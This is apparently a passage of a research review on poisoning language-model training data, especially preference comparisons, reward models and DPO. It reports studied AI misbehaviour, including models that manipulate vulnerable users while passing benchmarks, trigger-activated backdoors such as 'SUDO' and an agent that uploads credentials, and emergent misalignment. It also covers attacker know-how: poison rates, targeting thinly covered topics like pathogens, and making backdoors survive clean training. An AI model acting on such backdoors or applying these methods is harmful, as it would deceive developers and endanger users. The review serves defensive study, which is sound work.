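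Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study a different kind of damage: how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text. There is a simple argument that this damage should grow with the square of the poison rate $\varepsilon$. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises it only in proportion to the square of that distance. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth should therefore cut the damage to a hundredth.

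Their own pretraining runs did not follow this rule. The damage grew as a power of $\varepsilon$ that was not a whole number and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They show that such powers can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal, and they solve one case exactly, for a regression that clips extreme values. Let $q_\star$ describe how quickly extreme values become rare, with a larger number meaning fewer of them. The damage then grows as

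$$\varepsilon^{\,q_\star/(q_\star+2)} \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon^{\,2-2/q_\star}$$

The left-hand formula applies when the number of features grows in proportion to the dataset, so the number of examples per feature stays limited. The right-hand formula applies when every feature has ample data. If $q_\star=4$, cutting the poison rate tenfold divides the damage by about 5 when data is limited and by about 32 when it is ample. A low poison rate is therefore much less reassuring when each feature has few examples, which is a form of thin coverage. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also finds that formulas for ample data miss some effects of poisoning that appear when examples are scarce relative to features.

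When data is limited, the damage depends on the poison rate and the number of examples per feature, but not separately on the size of the dataset. Doing the same damage to a dataset with ten times as many examples and features would take ten times as much poison. This agrees with the share result in *Phantom Transfer*. But Halder and colleagues spread the poison evenly over the features and measure general quality, so their exponents do not apply to an attacker who concentrates on one area.

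### What might differ for comparisons

None of these experiments used comparisons. *Homeopathic Learning* cites one result from preference data, Rando and Tramèr's 2023 finding that poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a universal backdoor through RLHF. A threshold like this doesn't show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned examples was too low.

*Homeopathic Learning* reports a surprising backdoor that appears only after someone adds clean data, but this may have little practical importance for preference poisoning. A preference dataset almost always contains honest comparisons similar to the poisoned ones, so the necessary contrast is already there and adding more would change little. In the regression with 5,000 poisoned items, the first 5,000 matching clean items raise the trigger weight from 0.03 to 0.63, and the next 95,000 raise it only to 0.76.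 The finding may matter more to a developer who checks one vendor's comparisons by training a small test model on them alone, because that test would lack the contrast that the rest of the dataset later provides.

Each comparison also contrasts two responses to the same prompt. A name in that prompt cannot favour either response by itself, so a reward model has to learn a combination, such as a higher score for a harmful response when the name is present. If one model wrote both responses, hidden traces of a trait would largely cancel out, which might make subliminal attacks harder. If the attacker's model wrote only the preferred responses, the traces would remain, and each comparison would set text with the trait against text without it. That might teach the trait faster than the fine-tuning data in these experiments did. The comparison would not show whether the task or the trigger was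 responsible, since both are in the prompt that the two responses share.

All the poisoned items in these experiments were additions or replacements that the researchers wrote or generated, so they most resemble injected comparisons. Label flips might do more damage per item, because each flip also removes an honest comparison from the attacked area, where clean data gives the most protection.

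## How far a local corruption spreads

An attacker who corrupts comparisons about pathogens may not want the damage to spread to other subjects. Bad advice about medicine or money would add to the harm, but it would also make the developer more likely to notice the corruption. Experiments so far have had mixed results. The flipped comparisons in SAFER lowered a reward model's safety scores but not its chat scores, while a backdoor in PoisonBench also worked with years that no training comparison mentioned.

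### Reward models trained on one kind of bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for it in reward models.

They started with two strong open reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, that their developer had trained on 26 million comparisons. They then fine-tuned copies on 1,000 comparisons about either medical or financial advice, always marking the harmful response as better. In one comparison, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. Both responses recognize a febrile seizure, but the preferred one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the rejected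 one says the child needs to see a medical professional that day. Harmful and sound responses were similar in length and in how cautiously they were worded, so the models could not simply learn to prefer one style.

The test set had 799 comparisons covering eight kinds of advice, written by a different AI model from the one that wrote the training data. Before fine-tuning, neither reward model scored the harmful response higher in any comparison. The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored it higher after fine-tuning.

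| Type of advice | After politeness training | After harmful medical training | After harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Financial | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Legal | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medical | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

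The Qwen-based model gave similar results, with overall rates of 91.5% after medical training and 95.7% after financial training.

The politeness column is a control. Puri and Prakash trained a copy on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both responses were sound and the politer one won. This copy came to prefer some harmful responses, but far fewer. The politer responses also tended to be longer and more hedged. The harmful responses in the test were more hedged than the sound ones, so a learned preference for hedging may explain part of the 9.5%.

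The spread was weaker on questions less like the training data. On 800 comparisons about eight open-ended questions, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful response 16.9% of the time after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. The rates were 21% and 68% for a question about making a quick buck, but 0% and 3% for one about historical figures. The model had apparently learned something broader than bad medical or financial advice but narrower than a general preference for harm.

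A standard benchmark would have given only a weak warning. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after medical training and 79.0% after financial training, both still above the untouched Qwen-based model's 77.9%. Its safety score fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8% respectively. A developer who had the original model's scores might have investigated the drop, but someone who had downloaded only the corrupted model would have seen good scores.

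### How the ranking reversed

Puri and Prakash also examined what had changed inside the models. A reward model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h$, at the last token. It then combines them with a list of weights, $w$, to get the score:

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the lists $w$ and $h$, treated as directions in space. Fine-tuning hardly changed $w$ or the length of $h$, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the angle, with a smaller angle giving a higher score. The table gives the angles for the average sound response and the average harmful response in the Llama-based model.

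| Training | Angle, sound responses | Angle, harmful responses | Average lead of sound responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

All three kinds of fine-tuning, including the harmless one, pushed sound and harmful responses close together, which shrank the sound responses' 37-point lead to a gap of a few points in either direction. Only the harmful comparisons also turned the harmful responses slightly closer to $w$ than the sound ones. With the two so close together, a difference of little more than one degree was enough to reverse the ranking.

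The compression came before the preference reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 comparisons, it had removed about 70% of the difference between the angles. The model in medical training still preferred the harmful response only 8% of the time, even though no honest comparisons were mixed in. This isn't a measured threshold, because a run planned for only 160 comparisons would have used a different schedule of learning rates. Puri and Prakash also did not establish that the compression is necessary for a reversal.

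Benchmarks miss most of this because accuracy records only which response scored higher, not by how much. Wu found a similar mismatch after flipping labels at random. The preferred response's average lead halved when 16% of labels were false for the smaller reward model and 33% for the larger one, but accuracy did not fall proportionally. A shrinking lead is an imperfect sign of corruption, though, because harmless politeness training caused almost the same drop.

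### Language models trained on the same comparisons

Puri and Prakash trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same 1,000 comparisons. They measured how often each language model gave the harmful response a higher probability per token than the other response. Llama did so 25% of the time before training, 54% to 56% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% to 71% after DPO. For Qwen, the figures were 23%, 46% to 47% and 30% to 31%.

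These changes are much smaller than those in the reward models, and the language models' own answers changed even less. On the open-ended questions, supervised fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while DPO led to none in 800.

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than models trained directly on the comparisons with DPO. They may be right, but the two measures are not equivalent, since one compares scores and the other compares probabilities. DPO also keeps a model close to its starting point, which the reward models' loss did not do. The same poisoned comparisons could therefore produce a strong preference for harm in a reward model but barely any in a model trained with DPO.

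### False data among honest data

The study's main limitation is that every fine-tuning comparison was harmful. The honest comparisons had all come earlier, so nothing counteracted the false ones as the model learned them. An attack on a thinly covered area would usually put a few false comparisons among thousands of honest ones on other subjects. The study shows that a false preference can spread a long way, but not that it would in a mixed dataset.

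The best evidence on mixing good and bad data comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code, 75% of the answers had to be insecure. Below these levels, the model could look normal on tests while changing internally. With only 5% bad data, a feature linked to toxic characters in fiction and other text became more active.

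In other mixtures, the misbehaviour persisted only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

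They also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered this only to 22.3%. The ordinary chat taught the model to behave well in chat but did little to change its behaviour in contexts that resembled the insecure code.

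The type of clean data may explain why Wang's team saw broad misalignment at lower shares of bad data. Their clean examples were correct answers to the same kinds of questions, so no obvious feature of a prompt indicated when the model should answer badly. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the fish or code in a prompt indicated when to do so. This explanation fits the regression in the previous section, where clean data without the trigger tied the behaviour to the trigger.

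Training on clean data afterwards can also make a model look fixed when it isn't. Wang and colleagues used fewer than 150 examples of secure code to nearly eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński's team, however, found that after training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models passed the standard tests but could still misbehave in response to cues related to code.

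In an experiment closer to preference data, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In conversations resembling therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Its scores on tests of flattery and toxicity were no different from before.

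When all users rewarded harmful answers, the behaviour often spread to other types of conversation. Even then, the benchmark scores often did not change. A corruption that spreads is therefore easier to catch in principle, but a developer still needs a test that measures the right behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety data from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

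How far a corruption spreads also depends on which false items the data contains. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers to 45% of unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples (about 295) with the highest influence scores raised that rate to as much as 60%, while using the 5% with the lowest scores gave about 20%. Influence scores had worked poorly for choosing backdoor examples in Muhamed's experiments, but they worked here, usually better than a classifier that rated how harmful each example was. The test included no honest data, so it is unclear whether 295 examples would have any such effect in a normal dataset.

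### From one user's votes to other users' answers

A corruption can also spread from one person's conversations to everyone else's. The main attack that Hillel and colleagues tested used only prompts and votes. The attacker prompted the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one. After training, the researchers asked the model about the subject without the attacker's prompt, as any other user might. They simulated all of this on open models, not a live service.

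When 200 of the 2,000 items in a training set came from the attacker, the rate at which the model chose false statements about imaginary animals in multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training items, 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the imaginary animals and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as the original 200 poisoned items were enough to make the model write code with the planted flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel's team suggests that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to override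 what it has learned with a new claim.

When the team switched from single rated responses to DPO on comparisons about the imaginary animals, the success rate was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These rates are far lower than those in the main results, although the team describes them as comparable.

Adding ordinary feedback on other subjects did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This matches the regression's prediction that unrelated clean data has almost no effect. General knowledge scores barely changed here either.

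### OpenAI's goblins

A local reward error accidentally spread at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

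OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. But during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. A behaviour can evidently spread at a low rate while remaining far more common where it began.

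Reusing model outputs as training data may have spread the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins further. OpenAI found many examples with these creatures in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. If a poisoned model's outputs enter later training data in the same way, retiring that model might not remove the corruption.

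The episode gives no estimate of how many false comparisons would have a similar effect, because the cause was a badly designed incentive rather than a set of false labels, and OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward. It does show how a spreading error can escape routine checks, since users and employees noticed the goblins and no evaluation or training metric revealed them. They had an odd word to notice and count, which they would not have had if the model had started giving slightly worse advice.

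## From a poisoned reward model to the trained model's behaviour

A poisoned reward model affects users only through reinforcement learning, when it scores the policy's responses to the developer's prompts. If none of those prompts come from the corrupted area, or if the policy never writes the harmful response, the finished model is unaffected, even if the reward model ranks that response highest. Yang and colleagues point out that corrupted comparisons affect a policy less directly and less predictably than corrupted numerical rewards do.

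Thin coverage reduces the number of false labels an attacker needs to corrupt the reward model, but it can also work against the attacker, because an area with few comparisons may also have few prompts in reinforcement learning.

### The sampling bottleneck

Suppose that a developer uses 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, that 50 of them are about pathogens, and that an attacker has already reversed the reward model's preference on this subject. If the policy writes one response to each prompt, only 0.05% of its responses get a corrupted score. If it starts out refusing pathogen requests 99 times in 100, it will write 0.5 harmful responses on average in the whole run. There is a 61% chance that it writes none, in which case there is no harmful response to reward. Writing eight responses to each prompt would raise the average to four.

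We can also calculate how hard training pushes the policy. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the policy helps with a pathogen request, and let $\theta=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ be its log-odds, which start at $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\Delta$ be the harmful response's lead in reward and $u$ the area's share of the prompts. The average push on $\theta$ is proportional to

$$u\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\Delta-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

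The bracket reaches zero at the best policy under the usual objective. The factor $u\,\pi(1-\pi)$ doesn't change that end point, but it determines how fast training gets there. For the pathogen requests, the factor starts at about 0.000005. For an area with 20% of the prompts, where the policy already helps half the time, it starts at 0.05, ten thousand times as large. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so the policy may hardly have changed on the pathogen requests by then.

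Training takes much longer to make a harmful response common if the response starts out rare. If we ignore the penalty, raising its probability to 50% takes about eight times as long from 1% as from 10%, and about 76 times as long from 0.1% as from 10%.

Developers can choose the prompts for reinforcement learning separately from the comparisons, so an area can be rare in one set and common in the other. A new software tool might appear in thousands of reinforcement learning tasks but in hardly any comparisons, which would help an attacker. Corruption that spreads inside the reward model, as it did in Puri and Prakash's experiments, would also distort the scores on many more prompts. But what the policy learns about one subject carries over to others, so correct scores on requests about weapons or fraud would make it more likely to keep refusing requests about pathogens.

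### The first test with reinforcement learning

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, were the first to test whether poisoned comparisons could plant a general backdoor through the whole RLHF process. They used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, about 42,500 comparisons. In some of these, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and flipped the label. They wanted a model that would help with any harmful request containing this word and behave safely otherwise. They trained the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

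The reward model was easy to poison. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer response higher when the prompt contained the trigger. The researchers chose the poisoned comparisons at random, by how harmful they were, or only from conversations about murder.

| Poison rate | Poisoned comparisons | Random | Most harmful | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | – | – |
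| 0.5% | 210 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 430 | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | 26.9% | – |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% at every poison rate, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning. The larger reward model was no more resistant to it.

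Rando and Tramèr conclude that poisoning a single topic worked about as well as poisoning at random. That is clearly true from 4% upwards, but the single-topic attack was weaker at 0.5% and stronger at 1% and 3%. These gaps are too large to be chance variation in a test set of 2,200 comparisons, but they could easily come from which comparisons the researchers poisoned or from differences between training runs.

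The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr had the finished models answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then scored the answers with a clean reward model. For both sizes of policy, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the rate that was enough to push the reward model's accuracy below 50%.

At a poison rate of 3%, with the poisoned comparisons chosen at random, the attack failed after one pass of PPO over the prompts but succeeded after two. It also succeeded after one pass when all the poisoned comparisons were about murder, though the resulting backdoor had only a limited effect on other harmful requests.

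This last result is good evidence for the sampling bottleneck. The reward model poisoned with conversations about murder had an accuracy of 30.2% on triggered prompts from the whole test set, so it favoured harmful responses on many other topics too. But the researchers had reused the comparison prompts for PPO, so all the triggered prompts in reinforcement learning were about murder, and the policy apparently learned the backdoor mainly on that topic.

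Concentrating the poison on one topic, murder, reduced the amount needed from 5% to 3%, or from about 2,100 comparisons to 1,300. This reduction is modest, and it provides little evidence about rare topics, because murder made up at least 5% of the dataset. The policy would get far less training on a topic with 50 prompts.

The experiment also can't separate two effects of adding poison. More poisoned comparisons made the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences and gave PPO more triggered prompts. To isolate the bottleneck, researchers could train one poisoned reward model and vary only the number of triggered prompts in reinforcement learning.

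The result with two passes has the same problem. Two passes at 3% gave the policy more triggered prompts (about 2,550) than one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the reward model poisoned at 3% was also less corrupted, so the result is weak evidence against the near-constant poison count found in other backdoor experiments.

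The attack was possible because the reward model's training prompts were reused for reinforcement learning. If a developer collected a separate set for reinforcement learning, it would contain no prompts with "SUDO", so the policy would not be trained to respond to the trigger. An attack on a natural topic such as pathogens depends less on this reuse, since a separate set would probably include at least a few requests about the topic.

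### A policy that already misbehaves

The bottleneck should matter less if the policy already produces harmful responses before reinforcement learning begins. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by poisoning two stages of training, separately and together, in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

For supervised fine-tuning, they used 4,500 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary examples. They poisoned 2% of the refusals, about 90 examples, by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. This produced an attack success rate above 90% before any preference training. For the reward model, they used the same part of HH-RLHF as Rando and Tramèr and flipped up to 5% of the comparisons, with the trigger phrase in the prompts.

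Neither attack worked alone. After PPO with a clean reward model, the fine-tuning backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons also had almost no effect if the fine-tuning data was clean. When the team poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived in the three larger models but not in the smallest.

The sampling bottleneck would explain this. A policy trained on thousands of refusals seldom writes harmful answers, so a corrupted reward model has little to reinforce unless poisoned fine-tuning has taught the policy to write them. Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. They used one trigger phrase in fine-tuning and a different one in the reward model's comparisons, as two attackers unaware of each other might. The policy had learned to write harmful answers after one phrase, while the reward model favoured them after the other,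 and PPO left hardly any sign of either backdoor. However, this experiment used lower poison rates, and Sanderson's team did not report how often the policies wrote harmful answers during PPO.

Unlike Sanderson, Rando and Tramèr report that the attack works even when the supervised fine-tuning data is clean, although their main experiments included the poisoned data at that stage. The results may differ because Sanderson's starting models had trained on thousands of explicit refusals and were probably more cautious.

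By this reasoning, an attacker would do best in areas where the policy already often acts unsafely. Agent tasks may be one such area. All the open-weight models in Plaut's tests scored poorly on safety before he trained them on agent tasks, so a corrupted reward model would have had plenty of unsafe actions to reward. A chat model that almost always refuses requests about pathogens would be much harder to change, even if the preference data contained very few honest comparisons on the subject.

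### DPO has no sampling stage

Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, so it doesn't depend on what the policy happens to write. In the pathogen example, a false comparison pushes the log-odds of helping upward by an amount proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This has no factor of $\pi(1-\pi)$, so at the start of training the push is as strong for a response the policy writes once in a thousand times as for one it writes half the time.

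DPO should therefore be easier to poison than PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to poison a model trained with DPO. Like Rando and Tramèr, they added a trigger and flipped labels, using the same 42,500 comparisons. The 0.5% figure applies only to carefully chosen comparisons. They first trained a clean model with DPO, then poisoned the comparisons on which that model most strongly favoured the correct response.

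The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for the answers of a poisoned Llama 2 model after five passes over the training data.

| Poison rate | Random comparisons | Chosen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning about 210 selected comparisons did as much damage as poisoning 1,700 random ones. With random comparisons, the attack on DPO needed a poison rate of 4% to 5%, about the same as for PPO. Long training also mattered. After only two passes, the score at a poison rate of 0.5% was 2.09 with selected comparisons and 1.99 with random ones.

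Few attackers could choose comparisons this well. A contractor who labels whatever comes up cannot search the dataset for the best comparisons to poison, and which ones were best depended on the model. The top 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, but those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

Pathmanathan's team also tried flipping labels without a trigger, to make the model more harmful in general. They had to flip about 25% of the data, even when they chose which comparisons to flip. The attack had to overcome honest comparisons on every kind of harmful request, so the figure does not apply to one rare topic. But it fits the counting model, in which an attacker without a trigger needs a large local share of false labels.

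Sanderson's team compared DPO and PPO more directly. With clean fine-tuning data, DPO on randomly chosen poisoned comparisons reached a success rate of 92.8% at a poison rate of 1.5% and 100% at 2%, while poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect through PPO. When 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data (about 22 examples) were also poisoned, the DPO attack reached 100% success with only 1% of the comparisons poisoned.

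A more recent experiment had a much weaker result. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used DPO to make models speak negatively about AI whenever a prompt concerned AI. In the poisoned comparisons, which made up 10% of the total, the preferred response took a negative view of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia 2.8B, but only from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5 7B. The team ran each experiment once.

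After training, Pythia gave the negative response a higher probability than the other on 98.7% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so on 99.6%, up from 1.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the attack fell short despite this because DPO only trains a model to favour one response over another, whereas supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the desired response.

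For example, suppose a model gives a particular neutral answer 1% of the time, a particular negative answer 0.1% of the time, and other neutral answers the rest of the time. DPO can satisfy the poisoned comparison by cutting the probability of that particular neutral answer to 0.01%. The negative answer is then ten times as likely as that neutral one, but the model still gives a neutral answer 99.9% of the time.

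Harmful requests may be more vulnerable because a model can mostly either refuse or help, so lowering the probability of refusing leaves helping as the main option. That might be why DPO attacks worked so much better for Sanderson and Pathmanathan, and an attack on pathogen requests would presumably resemble theirs. But the experiments also differed in their models, triggers and length of training, and *PoisonBench* found that the success of the same DPO attack ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 points across models.

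In theory, DPO can also be the safer method. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, and more so the further the attacker's target is from that policy. Their analysis assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the corrupted reward. This assumption leaves out the sampling bottleneck, which is probably why the experiments suggest that DPO is less safe.

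Sanderson and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning uses fixed rules to determine the reward, such as whether a program passes its tests, so there are no preference comparisons for an attacker to corrupt. That helps with coding and mathematics, but nobody has a simple rule for deciding whether an answer about pathogens is too dangerous.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

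Developers often continue training a model after the stage that an attacker has poisoned. The sampling problem can then help the attacker, because clean training that never includes the trigger or the rare situation has little direct effect on the model's behaviour in those cases.

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. Some of the models wrote code with security flaws when a trigger was present. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors remained active after PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In one case, flawed code became slightly more common, which may have been chance or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

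The backdoors also survived supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but in Sanderson's results it succeeded, at least as far as tests can detect. Clean DPO and clean PPO both cut the success rate of the backdoor from fine-tuning to almost zero, even though the clean comparisons did not contain the trigger phrase. This may be because the clean training covered the same kind of request as the backdoor, and only about 90 examples had planted it.

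Sanderson and colleagues found that the backdoor reappeared when they poisoned the later stage as well, and they argue that clean training had therefore only deactivated it. These runs aren't strong evidence of a dormant backdoor, because the model never went through clean preference training. In a better test, they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not come back. However, a backdoor they had planted through DPO survived PPO with the poisoned reward model.

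### Backdoors in agents

Zhan's team tested whether a backdoor survives further training in agents that fix software. They planted a backdoor that made the agent upload a file of credentials when it read a certain comment in the code. They then trained the agent on 5,000 clean examples of software tasks, and after that with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for resolving issues. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 test inputs.

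| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning removed hardly any of the rest. When the trigger came at the first possible position, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 inputs the increase could easily be due to chance.

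Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker could prepare a backdoor to last longer. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model further before handing it over, to strengthen the backdoor and make it conflict less with ordinary training on software tasks. The backdoor's success rate was then 74% after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. This attacker supplies the entire model, so has far more control than one who corrupts a few comparisons.

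The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining seems to have lasted much better. In their largest model, the trigger that looked like an ordinary file path had a success rate of 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, and this hardly changed during clean DPO or reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The trigger made of rare punctuation started at 13.1%, and its success rate fell only slightly. The DPO stage used safety comparisons from HH-RLHF, which are chat conversations and presumably contained nothing about running commands.

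The gap between the two studies' success rates is smaller than it looks, because Hu gives the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and Zhan gives it only one. If an agent had an independent 7% chance of misbehaving on each attempt, it would misbehave at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time. An agent that performs the same kind of task all day gives an attacker many attempts, so even a low rate may be enough for an attack to succeed.

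The form of the poison made a large difference in Hu's experiments. The rates above come from poisoned documents that stated as fact that the trigger should lead to the command. When the documents instead showed an agent running the command, the final success rate with the ordinary path was only 3.2%. Hu's team suggests that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting a false belief about when to run a particular command. Larger models also kept the backdoor better. With the documents that stated the false belief as fact, and with the ordinary path, the final success rate was only 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

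None of these agent backdoors came from poisoned comparisons, and an attacker who relies on comparisons would first have to get the behaviour into the policy. Once it is there, later training may strengthen it. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make an almost inactive backdoor much stronger, though not if it was planted too weakly.

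## Detecting and limiting corruption in thinly covered areas

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, probably the first thing a developer who suspects poisoning would check, hardly helps in a thin area. The area of 50 comparisons in the worked example is 0.05% of the dataset, so a test set of 10,000 with the same mix of subjects would include about five comparisons from it. If the attack makes the model get all five wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, results on test sets of this size typically vary by about 0.3 points by chance.

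Jagielski and colleagues saw similar gaps in their classifier experiments. On film reviews, adding two false items for every honest one in a cluster lowered accuracy by up to 50.6 points in that cluster, but by less than 1 point elsewhere.

Scoring each area separately would make the damage visible. Suppose 90% of test labels are correct. A model that always prefers the safe response would agree with fewer than three of an area's five test labels only 0.9% of the time, while a fully reversed model would do so 99.1% of the time. But if the developer ran this test on 2,000 areas of the same size, about 17 uncorrupted areas would fail by chance. The developer would also have to divide the data the way the attacker did. Areas can combine topic, language and framing, such as requests about pathogens written in Spanish and framed as homework, so there are far more than 2,000 possible areas.

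### Rare labels and false labels

Searching for the false labels themselves is also difficult. A false label usually stands out because it contradicts many similar ones, but in a thinly covered area even an honest label may have few similar ones to agree with.

Feldman's theory of memorization implies that a useful rare item and a mislabelled one can look statistically the same during training. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a review of memorization research, explains that a model tends to memorize both, but only the useful item also improves the model's answers on similar test items. A developer needs correctly labelled test items of the same rare kind to observe that improvement.

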